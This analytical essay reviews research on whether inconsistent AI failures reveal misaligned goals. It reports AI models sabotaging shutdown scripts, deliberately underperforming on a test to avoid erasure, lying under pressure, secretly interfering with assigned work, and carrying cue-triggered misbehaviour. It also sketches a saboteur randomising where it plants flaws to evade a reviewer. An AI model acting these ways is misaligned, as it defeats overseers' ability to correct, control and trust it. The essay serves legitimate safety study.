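An agent may also fail on long tasks because its aim gets lost or changes on the way. *The Horizon Gap* treats this separately from failure caused by actions becoming less accurate, but both can produce the same variance in the accumulation model. Suppose the machine follows its aim perfectly, but the aim shifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 per step. The variance is again 0.90 after 10 steps and 9.00 after 100. In this case, it would be correct to conclude from the variance that no stable goal lies behind the failures.

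In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents keep a goal in a simulated stock market. Each agent was instructed to maximise profit, but received news and messages in favour of reducing emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while the newer models, from 2025, showed practically no drift.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Some continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to think first, generally seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit, and most others varied considerably from run to run. Part of that variation came from the simulation, which changed the available stocks and messages each time.

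It is often unclear whether such an agent has lost its goal or is carrying it out badly. In a related test, the goal switched from reducing emissions to making a profit, and several models invested new money for profit but kept their environmental stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions required agents to use the whole budget. But the models may have overlooked the stocks or misunderstood the instructions. In the takeover test, GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when its instructions explicitly stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

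In *Vending-Bench*, agents generally stagnated well after their memory had filled up, so the breakdowns weren't directly tied to running out of memory. But many agents shorten their records as they work, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can remove safety constraints given at the start of a task, because nothing in the later work refers to them until the agent violates one. An agent that loses a constraint this way may still pursue its task competently. If the constraint survives only on some runs, the violations will look random to an observer, although each has a definite cause.

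## Deliberate randomness, indifference and ambiguous questions

Noisy beliefs, early stopping and slips all lead to mistakes by the system's own standards. But its runs can also differ when it makes no mistake. A footballer who takes penalties shouldn't always shoot to the same side, even though the aim is always to score.

### Randomness as the best policy

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, uses the penalty kick to illustrate a simple game called matching pennies. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the ball goes to, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. Suppose the kicker scores whenever the two choose different sides and never otherwise. If the kicker shoots left with probability k, a goalkeeper who always dives left saves a fraction k of the shots, and one who always dives right saves 1 − k. A goalkeeper who has worked out the kicker's habits will choose the better of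 these, so the kicker can only be sure of

SCORING RATE = 1 − max(k, 1 − k)

A kicker who shoots left 70% of the time can count on scoring only 30% of the time. This guaranteed scoring rate is highest, at 50%, when the kicker shoots left half the time. The same reasoning applies to the goalkeeper. If both choose sides at random with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, and no other pair of strategies has this property.

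Suppose an examiner takes the ideal mix as the target and scores each kick by squared distance. The target is (0.5, 0.5), a kick to the left is (1, 0) and a kick to the right is (0, 1), so every kick has an error of 0.5. The ideal kicker's average matches the target, so the bias is zero and the variance share is 1. A kicker who always shoots left has the same total error, but all of it is bias, so the share is 0. By this measure, the ideal kicker is maximally incoherent and the kicker who always shoots left is perfectly coherent, even though no goalkeeper can outguess the first and any observant one can stop the second.

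A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that randomising is often optimal, so an expert player of games where it is optimal would count as heavily incoherent however well it played. Defining incoherence this way would then mean dismissing as noise the behaviour of powerful systems in settings that are both valuable and dangerous.

Icard sets out a standard reply from decision theory. The expected value of a random mix of options is the weighted average of their values, so it can't exceed the value of the best option. A kicker who thinks the goalkeeper will dive left with probability 0.6 expects to score 60% of the time by shooting right, but only 50% of the time by tossing a coin to pick a side. An agent with definite beliefs about its opponent therefore never needs to randomise.

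Icard accepts the mathematics but thinks real agents still have good reasons to randomise. A kicker may have no time to form reliable beliefs about a clever goalkeeper, and tossing a coin at least guarantees an even chance. Limited memory is a more surprising reason, because it applies even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

In one of Icard's examples, a machine watches flips of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and has to keep guessing which. It can remember only its current guess. Without randomness, the best it can do is guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. By 500 flips this is barely better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once. If the machine instead switches back to guessing 99% after about 3% of heads, chosen at random, it is right about 77% of the time. Two runs on the same flips can then end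 in different guesses, even though the machine has one aim and the best policy its memory allows.

Separate runs of a language model usually share no memory either. Suppose a company uses a model to process invoices, one per run, and wants a tenth of them audited thoroughly. No run can count the others' audits, so a sensible policy is for each run to audit its invoice thoroughly with probability 0.1.

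### Exploration

An agent that is still learning has a further reason to vary its choices. Icard's example is a diner who knows one good dish at a restaurant but hasn't tried the rest of the menu. A common way to balance the known dish against the others is the softmax rule, which chooses better-looking options more often without ignoring the rest:

PROBABILITY OF OPTION i = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σ exp(vⱼ / T)

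Here v is an option's estimated value and T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If two dishes have estimated values of 1 and 0.5 and the temperature is 0.5, the weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, so the diner orders the dish with the higher estimate 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1 the split is about 99 to 1, and at 5 it is nearly even. Language models use the same formula to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities.

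Ordering the second dish can be worthwhile even though it looks worse. Suppose its true value is 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, which gives the estimate of 0.5. Trying it once loses the diner 0.5 on average. But a quarter of the time, the diner learns that it is better than the first dish by 1 and can order it on every later visit, an expected gain of 0.25 per visit. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if more than two visits remain afterwards, but not on the last visit, when the diner can no longer use what they learn.

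The diner could do this without randomness, by planning to try the second dish first. But Icard notes that finding the best plan becomes computationally intractable in longer problems of this kind, whereas adding some noise is easy. The Go program AlphaZero, for instance, randomises which moves it explores.

The LessWrong commenter similarly argued that a language model may do different things in different episodes for good reasons, and that a model that never varied would be largely useless for creative writing.

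It is doubtful, though, that today's models vary because doing so serves a goal. The random numbers come from outside the model, and developers or users set the temperature. Training could still produce a useful mix of outputs. A model trained to take penalties against a good goalkeeper, for example, should learn to give each side a probability of 50%. But training on human preferences, which is common, severely reduces the diversity of a model's output as a side effect, according to the essay *Generative AI mode collapse*. The variation that survives may be left over from learning to predict varied human text.

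### Where randomising pays

A model scores best on exam questions by always giving the answer it estimates is most likely to be correct, so deliberate randomness doesn't help. Unpredictability doesn't improve a software repair either. An agent may explore several repairs within a run, but the unit tests check only the final one. Deliberate randomness therefore explains little of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured.

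The objection has more force against their forecast about advanced AI, because such systems would also act in markets, negotiations and computer security, where opponents can exploit predictable behaviour. A misaligned system could have the same reason to vary its behaviour. For example, a saboteur might plant one flaw in a program with ten modules, knowing that a reviewer has time to inspect only one. The reviewer could learn where to look if the saboteur always chose the same module, but would find the flaw only a tenth of the time if it chose at random on each run.

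Each module's unit test then passes on nine runs in ten, so the variance share is 0.9. The system pursues the same wrong goal on every run, yet the weak form of the argument from variance would conclude that it is not consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The variance share also depends on what the examiner scores. A single test of whether the whole program is free of flaws would fail every time, and all the error would be bias.

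### Having no preference

People who don't care which of two things they get will still name one if they have to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models this kind of forced choice. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked the models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and converted the answers into a probability of preferring one outcome to the other.

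They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, equals 0.5 when the two means are the same. A model that has no preference and always answers "A" also gets 0.5, because swapping the options changes which outcome "A" refers to. Its preferences would seem inconsistent, although it gave the same answer every time.

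The utilities fitted larger models' choices better, and those choices were more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent values, some of them disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this ranking arose because the model had no neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders, and repeated the test three times. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale.

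This shows that the ranking depended on the format, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from fitted utilities. The neutral answer may also be something the model learned to say. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that a model might deny such a preference when asked outright but reveal it in its choices.

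A small lean can also turn into a dramatic rate of exchange. Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of N lives as

U(N) = a ln N + b

In a made-up example, suppose that for two countries a is 0.1, the values of b differ by 0.23 and every variance is 0.5. When choosing between one life from each, the model picks the favoured country 59% of the time, which is close to chance. But because the model hardly responds to the number of lives, it takes ten from the other country to equal one from the favoured country. A rate of ten to one therefore need not reflect a strong preference.

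Models were not choosing at random across all 500 outcomes. If they had been, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would have formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. But Graham and colleagues suggest that an indifferent model might follow a weak, steady cue, such as its associations with a country's name. That would also produce a ranking with few cycles.

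Researchers can distinguish a preference from such a cue by improving the option a model chose and having it choose again. Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, in which models at every capability level often failed to choose the improved version of an option they had picked before. This suggests that many forced choices don't reflect a stable preference for what the options offer.

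Khan and colleagues found that five models also answered opinion surveys differently when the format changed. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. They ran these tests at temperature 0, so random sampling is an unlikely cause. A model with firm opinions would presumably have changed its answers less.

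Indifference is a plausible source of variance on some of the safety questions that Hägele and colleagues used, because a model with no view about its own survival must still pick an answer if the format offers only fixed choices. Indifference is a less plausible source on science questions. A model may have no reason to choose between two answers that it considers equally likely, but this is because it lacks knowledge, and it still has a reason to give the right answer.

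### Questions with more than one reading

A system with one goal can also interpret the same request differently on different runs. Suppose someone asks an assistant on a Wednesday to book a room for "next Friday". Some people would mean the Friday two days away and others the one nine days away. If the assistant is trying to do what the user wants, its variance share is 0.7 when it picks the intended date on 70% of runs, and 0 when it always picks the other date.

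The assistant could find out which Friday the user meant by asking, but not by knowing more about the world. It may therefore act inconsistently when it has to book immediately, even if it would behave the same way every time when allowed to ask. Examiners usually try to write questions with a single reading. Bug reports can be vaguer, and only one interpretation may pass the unit tests, so ambiguity could account for some of the variance on coding tasks. Graham and colleagues also suspect that ambiguity explains some reports of models resisting shutdown.

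The 175 questions were designed to have only one sensible answer each, which would rule out both ambiguity and indifference. They are short and clear, and either the stakes are high or one answer is plainly desirable. They cover six areas, including moral choices, urgent advice, AI safety and the model's knowledge of itself. One question asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, and another asks what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. Models answer in their own words, so a model can respond that a question is unclear, and giving that response every time counts as consistent.

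Claude Opus 4.8 read each model's 20 answers to a question side by side and grouped them into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Differences in wording didn't matter. Graham and colleagues then scored the question by the entropy of these groups, using the same formula as for semantic entropy, in units called nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of positions:

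| How the 20 answers divide | Entropy (nats) | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 agree | 0 | 1 |
| 19 against 1 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 10 against 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Five groups of 4 | 1.61 | 5 |
| All 20 conflict | 3.00 | 20 |

The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get this score if one of its 20 answers disagreed with the rest on 30% of the questions and all 20 agreed on the others. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

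Graham and colleagues compared these models with versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on one narrow kind of example, such as code with undisclosed security flaws or answers that exploited a scoring rule instead of doing the task. Researchers build such models to study misalignment. Their average entropy was higher by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. The model trained on insecure code had an average entropy of 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 conflicting positions per question. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one.

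Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. Mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored the original consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics answers. Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials and don't consider them conclusive.

The grouping seems reliable. When Claude Opus 4.8 saw the same answers again in a different order, 92% of its verdicts on whether they contained a contradiction stayed the same. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with Claude Opus 4.8 equally often. On 87 artificial sets of answers with known groupings, Claude Opus 4.8 made no mistakes.

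The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Graham and colleagues decided which questions were clear and important, and they have no independent test of those judgements. They acknowledge that many questions concern behaviour that companies specifically train into their models, which may favour the commercial models over the altered ones. Two of the most contradictory models had become worse at school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of their scores. Twenty runs can also easily miss rare behaviour.

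A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is coherent in general, as Graham and colleagues say. They argue only that part of the inconsistency reported for ordinary models may come from ambiguity or indifference. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because their questions were also easier than the science and coding tasks, and models may have answered consistently because they could answer them correctly. A more direct test would reword ambiguous questions to make them clear, without changing their difficulty, and see whether the variation fell.

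The study also provides little evidence about long reasoning, where Hägele and colleagues found the highest variance shares. Graham and colleagues turned reasoning off in most of the models that offer it and set it low in the other three, o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues had tested the same three on much harder tasks. A model that answers short, clear questions consistently may still vary a lot after thousands of words of reasoning.

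The altered models are the best case for reading variation as a sign that a system has no stable goal. When the insecure-code model was asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, one answer was that it sought power and another was that it wanted to make the world a better place. Neither indifference nor ambiguity easily explains this contradiction, so it is good evidence against a single aim shared by all the model's runs. But each run consisted of one answer, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have kept to either aim over a long task, as the goal sampler does.

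## Whether systematic error means a misaligned goal, and the reverse

A model that fails in the same way on every run does not necessarily have a misaligned goal. The repeated failure shows only that its cause stays the same from run to run, and that cause could be a false belief, a missing ability or a misleading request. Such a model may seem to have a single, wrong goal because it doesn't contradict itself as the insecure-code model did. Hägele and colleagues draw this conclusion when they equate bias-dominated failure with systematic misalignment.

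### Mistakes that repeat without a wrong goal

In van Buuren's experiment, GPT-4o-mini named the Asian football body on every run until it received the passage explaining what AFC meant. The error came from a false belief, which the passage corrected.

Bias can also come from miscalibration, which is confidence that doesn't match how often one is right. Suppose a model answers many two-option questions and is right 60% of the time. If it is well calibrated, it gives each pick a probability of 0.6. Its error on a question is the squared difference between that probability and 1 if the pick is right, or 0 if the pick is wrong. Its average error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. An overconfident model that makes the same picks but always states 0.9 has an average error of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. The extra 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6.

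If neither model changes its probabilities between runs, both have zero variance and all their error is bias. Even the well-calibrated model, which judges its own knowledge correctly, counts as bias-dominated. The overconfident model could remove the extra 0.09 by stating lower probabilities, without changing any of its picks. Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models for such probabilities on science questions, so some of the bias they measured may be uncertainty that stays the same between runs.

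A model that lacks an ability also fails the same way each time, which is why RobertM wanted to separate lack of ability from lack of propensity. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability could cause. That holds if we consider only the behaviour, but the two respond differently to incentives. A bigger prize might lead a pupil who is failing long division on purpose to get it right, but it won't help a pupil who can't do it.

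### Mistakes that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from the AI platform Hugging Face with 349 models and one from Stanford's Helm project with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

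On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also tended to agree with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed.

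So these mistakes are partly systematic, because if either model in a pair spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, the two would agree only at the random rate. A shared misaligned goal is an unlikely explanation, since rival companies would have had to train it into their models separately, and a particular wrong answer about anatomy serves no obvious goal.

Shared training text is more plausible, but the agreement doesn't prove it, because some wrong options are easier to mistake for the right answer. If one of three wrong options accounts for 70% of mistakes and the others for 15% each, two models that learned independently will agree on about 54% of the questions they both get wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because every model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong for the same choice. Both effects may help explain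 why accurate models agree more. These models get the straightforward questions right, so tricky and faulty ones make up more of their errors.

Shared mistakes can do systematic harm without any goal behind them. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been poor candidates, since every firm had the same job description, but this result could occur without any model aiming to exclude anyone.

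### Two kinds of bias

Hägele and colleagues recognise that bias has more than one source, and they split it into two parts:

BIAS = BIAS(MESA) + BIAS(SPEC)

BIAS(MESA) is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, which is what its developers rewarded. MESA comes from "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. BIAS(SPEC), where SPEC is short for "specification", is how far the training objective departs from what the developers intended.

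Suppose developers want a heating system to keep a building at 20 degrees, but their thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, so training rewards a true temperature of 22. The finished system keeps the building at 25 on average. BIAS(SPEC) is 2 and BIAS(MESA) is 3, which gives a total bias of 5.

BIAS(SPEC) depends only on the developers' scoring, so it would be 2 whatever the system did. BIAS(MESA) depends on the system, but we can't tell from it what the system is aiming for. The system might be aiming for 25 degrees, or aiming for 22 and either overshooting or misjudging how warm the building is. The two parts can also cancel. If the system averaged 20 degrees, BIAS(MESA) would be −2 and the total bias would be zero, even though the system would be departing from its training objective.

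The split also depends on which situations the test includes. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking a coin. If the coin is at the right end of every training level, both goals produce the same behaviour, and an agent that masters those levels has no bias of either kind. When someone moves the coin, the agent runs past it every time.

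In the coin example, the repeated failure comes from a wrong goal, or at least a wrong habit, but measuring bias on the training levels could not have revealed it. Hägele and colleagues expect BIAS(MESA) to approach zero as models become more capable. The example shows that it can be zero on familiar tasks even when the system has learned the wrong thing.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Tracing a repeated failure to its cause is harder when the behaviour looks like what a system with its own agenda would do. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave AI models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model was told that the computer it was running on would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

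If we score each run by whether the model allowed the shutdown, o3 passed 21% of the time, so its variance share was 0.21. The failure was therefore bias-dominated, which on Hägele and colleagues' reading would mean that o3 consistently pursued the wrong goal.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to allow shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script on some runs. Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that had shut down couldn't finish the problems. When Schlatter and colleagues made the priority clearer, resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

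Schlatter and colleagues considered a survival drive as a possible explanation. Every model they tested resisted more often after a warning that it would never run again. But they thought the models probably recognised this warning as fiction, and models that explained their sabotage often cited the need to finish the task.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. The last column below applies the pass/fail formula to their results.

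| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliant runs | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% | 0.07 |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% | 0.84 |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% | Undefined |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% | Undefined |

Changing the wording moved the same model from bias-dominated failure to variance-dominated failure, and then to no failure, while its training and any lasting goals from it stayed the same. The 7% is not comparable with the results for o3, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda also counted harmless detours, such as saving answers before the shutdown, as failures.

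Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read Gemini's reasoning. In the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included statements that it had to finish the main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these runs, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle. The instructions that gave shutdown precedence also worked in all 500 runs with o3 and with o4-mini. All three models always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour, and that it pointed to a risk of accidents more than of misalignment.

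A commenter under the post by Schlatter and colleagues offered a more specific explanation. Reasoning models spend much of their training on tasks that a program grades, and the commenter suspected that they act as if a hidden program were still grading them. The commenter rewrote the instructions to award points for shutting down when told to. Resistance fell to 0 of 100 runs for each of o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 of 100 for codex-mini. It stayed at or below 2% even with the warning that the model would never run again. The commenter had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the fairest test.

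On this account, the cause lies partly in BIAS(SPEC). Training rewarded finished tasks, whereas the developers wanted finished tasks and obedience.

One commenter under the DeepMind post was less reassured, arguing that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, including an innocent one such as finishing a maths problem. On this view, the models may well have reasoned that shutdown would interfere with their task, but gave priority to explicit instructions when they had them. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the two DeepMind researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a task set by the user is different from a general drive to survive that training has instilled. If developers can set a model's goals in each session, they can also tell it that shutdown always takes priority.

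Another commenter doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to let go of the pen if anyone came to take it wouldn't hide the pen. DeepMind replied by comparing the test to an escape room, where a player who is told that picking up a key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is to get around this.

The experiments are good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, because such a drive should have caused some resistance even when the instructions were clear. But misreading may not explain all the disobedience, since Codex-mini still disobeyed about half the time when its instruction left little room for misunderstanding. It seems to have prioritized finishing the task over obeying, which is unintended but less alarming than prioritizing survival.

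Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), found a similar pattern when models seemed to fail a test on purpose. DeepSeek R1 read that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not release it and would erase its knowledge of the subject. It could score near 100%, but on 60.5% of runs it scored 50% or less. In its reasoning, it often quoted a sentence saying that the test would determine whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and moved the rule to a note about past changes to the file, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for o3.

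These edits made the threat less conspicuous, so they may have weakened a motive as well as a misunderstanding. The conclusion is more convincing for R1, whose full reasoning is visible. It is disputed for o3, which has also underperformed in versions of the test whose instructions never mentioned deployment.

The same question about motives arises in later University of California research, covered by Fortune (2026), in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. Suggested explanations included imitation of how humans protect one another and a general aversion to harming other agents. Of these, only the aversion would be a goal of the model's own.

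### False statements and false beliefs

When the failure is a false statement rather than an action, researchers can ask the model about the same fact in another setting. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses this method to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. Three others ask about the fact neutrally, and for yes-or-no facts, two more ask about it indirectly.

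The test begins with the pressure prompt. The neutral questions come afterwards, and Ren and colleagues treat the answer as the model's belief only if it is consistent. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the truth. The possible combinations are:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Honest and accurate |
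| True | False | Lie |
| False | The same falsehood | Honest mistake |
| False | True | Counts as a lie |

A model that lies on every run and one that is mistaken on every run can give the same false answers. Their statements would then have the same bias, but the neutral questions distinguish them. In the last row, the model contradicted its own belief, but its statement was correct, so there is no error to decompose.

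Early-2025 models lied on between 27% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest, so greater knowledge doesn't prevent false statements of this kind.

A lie still doesn't show that the model has a misaligned goal. Some of the pressure prompts ask for text that would deceive other people, so a model may lie because it is obeying its user. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of testing for it separately. Their method also relies on the model answering the neutral questions honestly. A model that lied there too would appear to be mistaken rather than dishonest.

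### Why a capable system might err consistently

All this weakens the inference from bias to a wrong goal, but the reverse inference could still hold. If a wrong goal reliably produced repeated errors, developers could take comfort from errors that don't repeat. The best argument for this is that of the LessWrong commenter, apparently David Johnston, who expects capable systems with wrong objectives to fail consistently. Its steps are roughly these:

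1. Suppose that capability develops ahead of alignment, so that a system becomes good at achieving many things before training has fixed what it should achieve.
2. Such a system may pursue a wrong objective, and do so competently.
3. In most situations, a competent system knows which action serves its objective best.
4. It has no reason to choose at random unless randomising works at least as well.
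5. So it will take the same wrong action on every run, and its failures will be mostly bias.
6. If alignment instead keeps up with capability, the remaining failures are ordinary mistakes, which need not repeat.
7. High variance in a very capable system is therefore evidence that alignment has kept up.

Sohl-Dickstein applies the same reasoning to a system that hides its goal, claiming that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias. The argument requires only that consistent failure be more common among misaligned systems than among well-aligned systems that make mistakes, not that every misaligned system fail consistently.

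The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely variance-dominated failure is if alignment keeps up than if it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Someone who was evenly undecided and then observed such failure should put the chance that alignment has fallen behind at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. If misaligned systems often failed inconsistently too, and the second probability were 0.5, the chance would be about 45%, only slightly below the initial 50%. The commenter thought the actual experiments gave only very slight support to the idea that far more capable systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming.

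Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that competence comes first. A language model that produces text step by step is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next according to some rule. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not optimise one. In a rebuttal included in RobertM's post, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training finds them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that every desirable property takes work to instil. But this gives no reason to expect competence to take more work to instil than the right goal, so it doesn't settle the first premise.

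Other premises have exceptions that don't depend on which comes first. A system whose beliefs vary between runs may have a different best guess each time, contrary to the third premise. The fourth premise allows for randomising, which can help a saboteur avoid detection.

### Goals that depend on the context

The fifth premise also assumes that the system has the same goal on every run. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models whose bad behaviour depended on small cues in the prompt. In one experiment, they further trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also asked it to format its answers like computer code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

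In another experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones contained fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It answered factual questions as accurately as the original GPT-4o, so general damage probably doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

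Whether such failures count as bias or variance depends on which prompts the examiner treats as the same task. Suppose a cue appears in one prompt out of ten, and the model always misbehaves when it does. If the examiner treats all ten prompts as one task, the pass rate and the variance share are both 0.9. If the prompts with the cue are a separate task, the model fails that task every time and its variance share is 0.

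With the code-style prompt, GPT-4o behaved well on 77.7% of runs overall. The variance share for those answers is therefore at most 0.78, and could be much lower if a few questions produced most of the failures.

These results show that misaligned behaviour can depend on context, but they only partly counter the commenter's argument. A model that gives a misaligned answer on a fifth of runs is not clearly pursuing a goal, even when the cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned "conditional personas", different characters for different prompts. They also found that after further training on 10,000 harmless examples, a model could pass the ordinary questions but still misbehave when prompts contained code-related cues.

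Graham and colleagues restored two models' consistency by mixing harmless data into their training, but those models may have become consistent only on questions without the relevant cues. Nobody has tested this on the two models, which were trained on politically slanted economics answers rather than insecure code.

In the extreme case, a system with a misaligned goal behaves well whenever anyone measures it, so the goal adds neither bias nor variance to the measured error.

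### The same harmful step towards different outcomes

A system's final outcomes can also vary widely even though it does the same harmful thing on the way to each. The commenter who argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal also made this point. Even if each run of a model had a different final goal, as in the goal sampler, each could independently work out that it should avoid shutdown or gain more power. The danger would then be about the same as with one lasting goal.

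Suppose an AI system manages a budget of 100 that its owners want divided equally among four projects. On each run it picks one project at random, switches off the approval system that would have stopped it, and gives that project everything. Over many runs each project receives the intended 25 on average, so the allocations have no bias and a variance share of 1. But the AI switches off the approval system on every run, so if the examiner scores that step instead of the allocations, all the error is bias.

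This example partly supports the commenter's argument, because the systematic behaviour shows up as bias when the examiner scores the right step. But the examiner has to know which step that is, and benchmarks that record only final results would miss the behaviour.

The choice of what to score matters for real models too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times through a simulated workplace in which it had objected to a planned piece of work. It interfered with the work in 19 runs, secretly in 11 and openly in 8. If any interference counts as failure, the pass rate and the variance share are both 0.05. Both are 0.45 if only secret interference counts, and 0.60 if only open interference does.

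The same 20 runs can therefore be bias-dominated or variance-dominated, although the model's goal was apparently to stop the work in nearly all of them. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures, and 20 runs give only a rough estimate of each rate. But the gap between 0.05 and 0.60 comes from scoring the same runs differently.

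## Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an agent fails a task on eight runs out of thirty, in a different way each time. At least six explanations fit:

- It has the right goal, but its beliefs about how to reach it vary between runs.
- It has the right goal, but stops too early when working out what to do.
- It varies its behaviour deliberately, because randomness serves its goal.
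- It draws a new goal at the start of each run, like the goal sampler.
- It has no goal.
- It has a stable wrong goal, but pursues it imprecisely, like an archer who shoots at the wrong target in a gusty wind.

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator has to change something about the task or look at what happens during a run, because more runs of the same kind would only measure the failures more precisely.

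### How much a finding is worth

A finding favours one explanation over another if it is more likely under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a high variance share has probability 0.8 in a noisy goal-directed system and 0.9 in a system without a goal. Observing a high share then favours the absence of a goal by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now think there is a 53% chance that the system has no goal.

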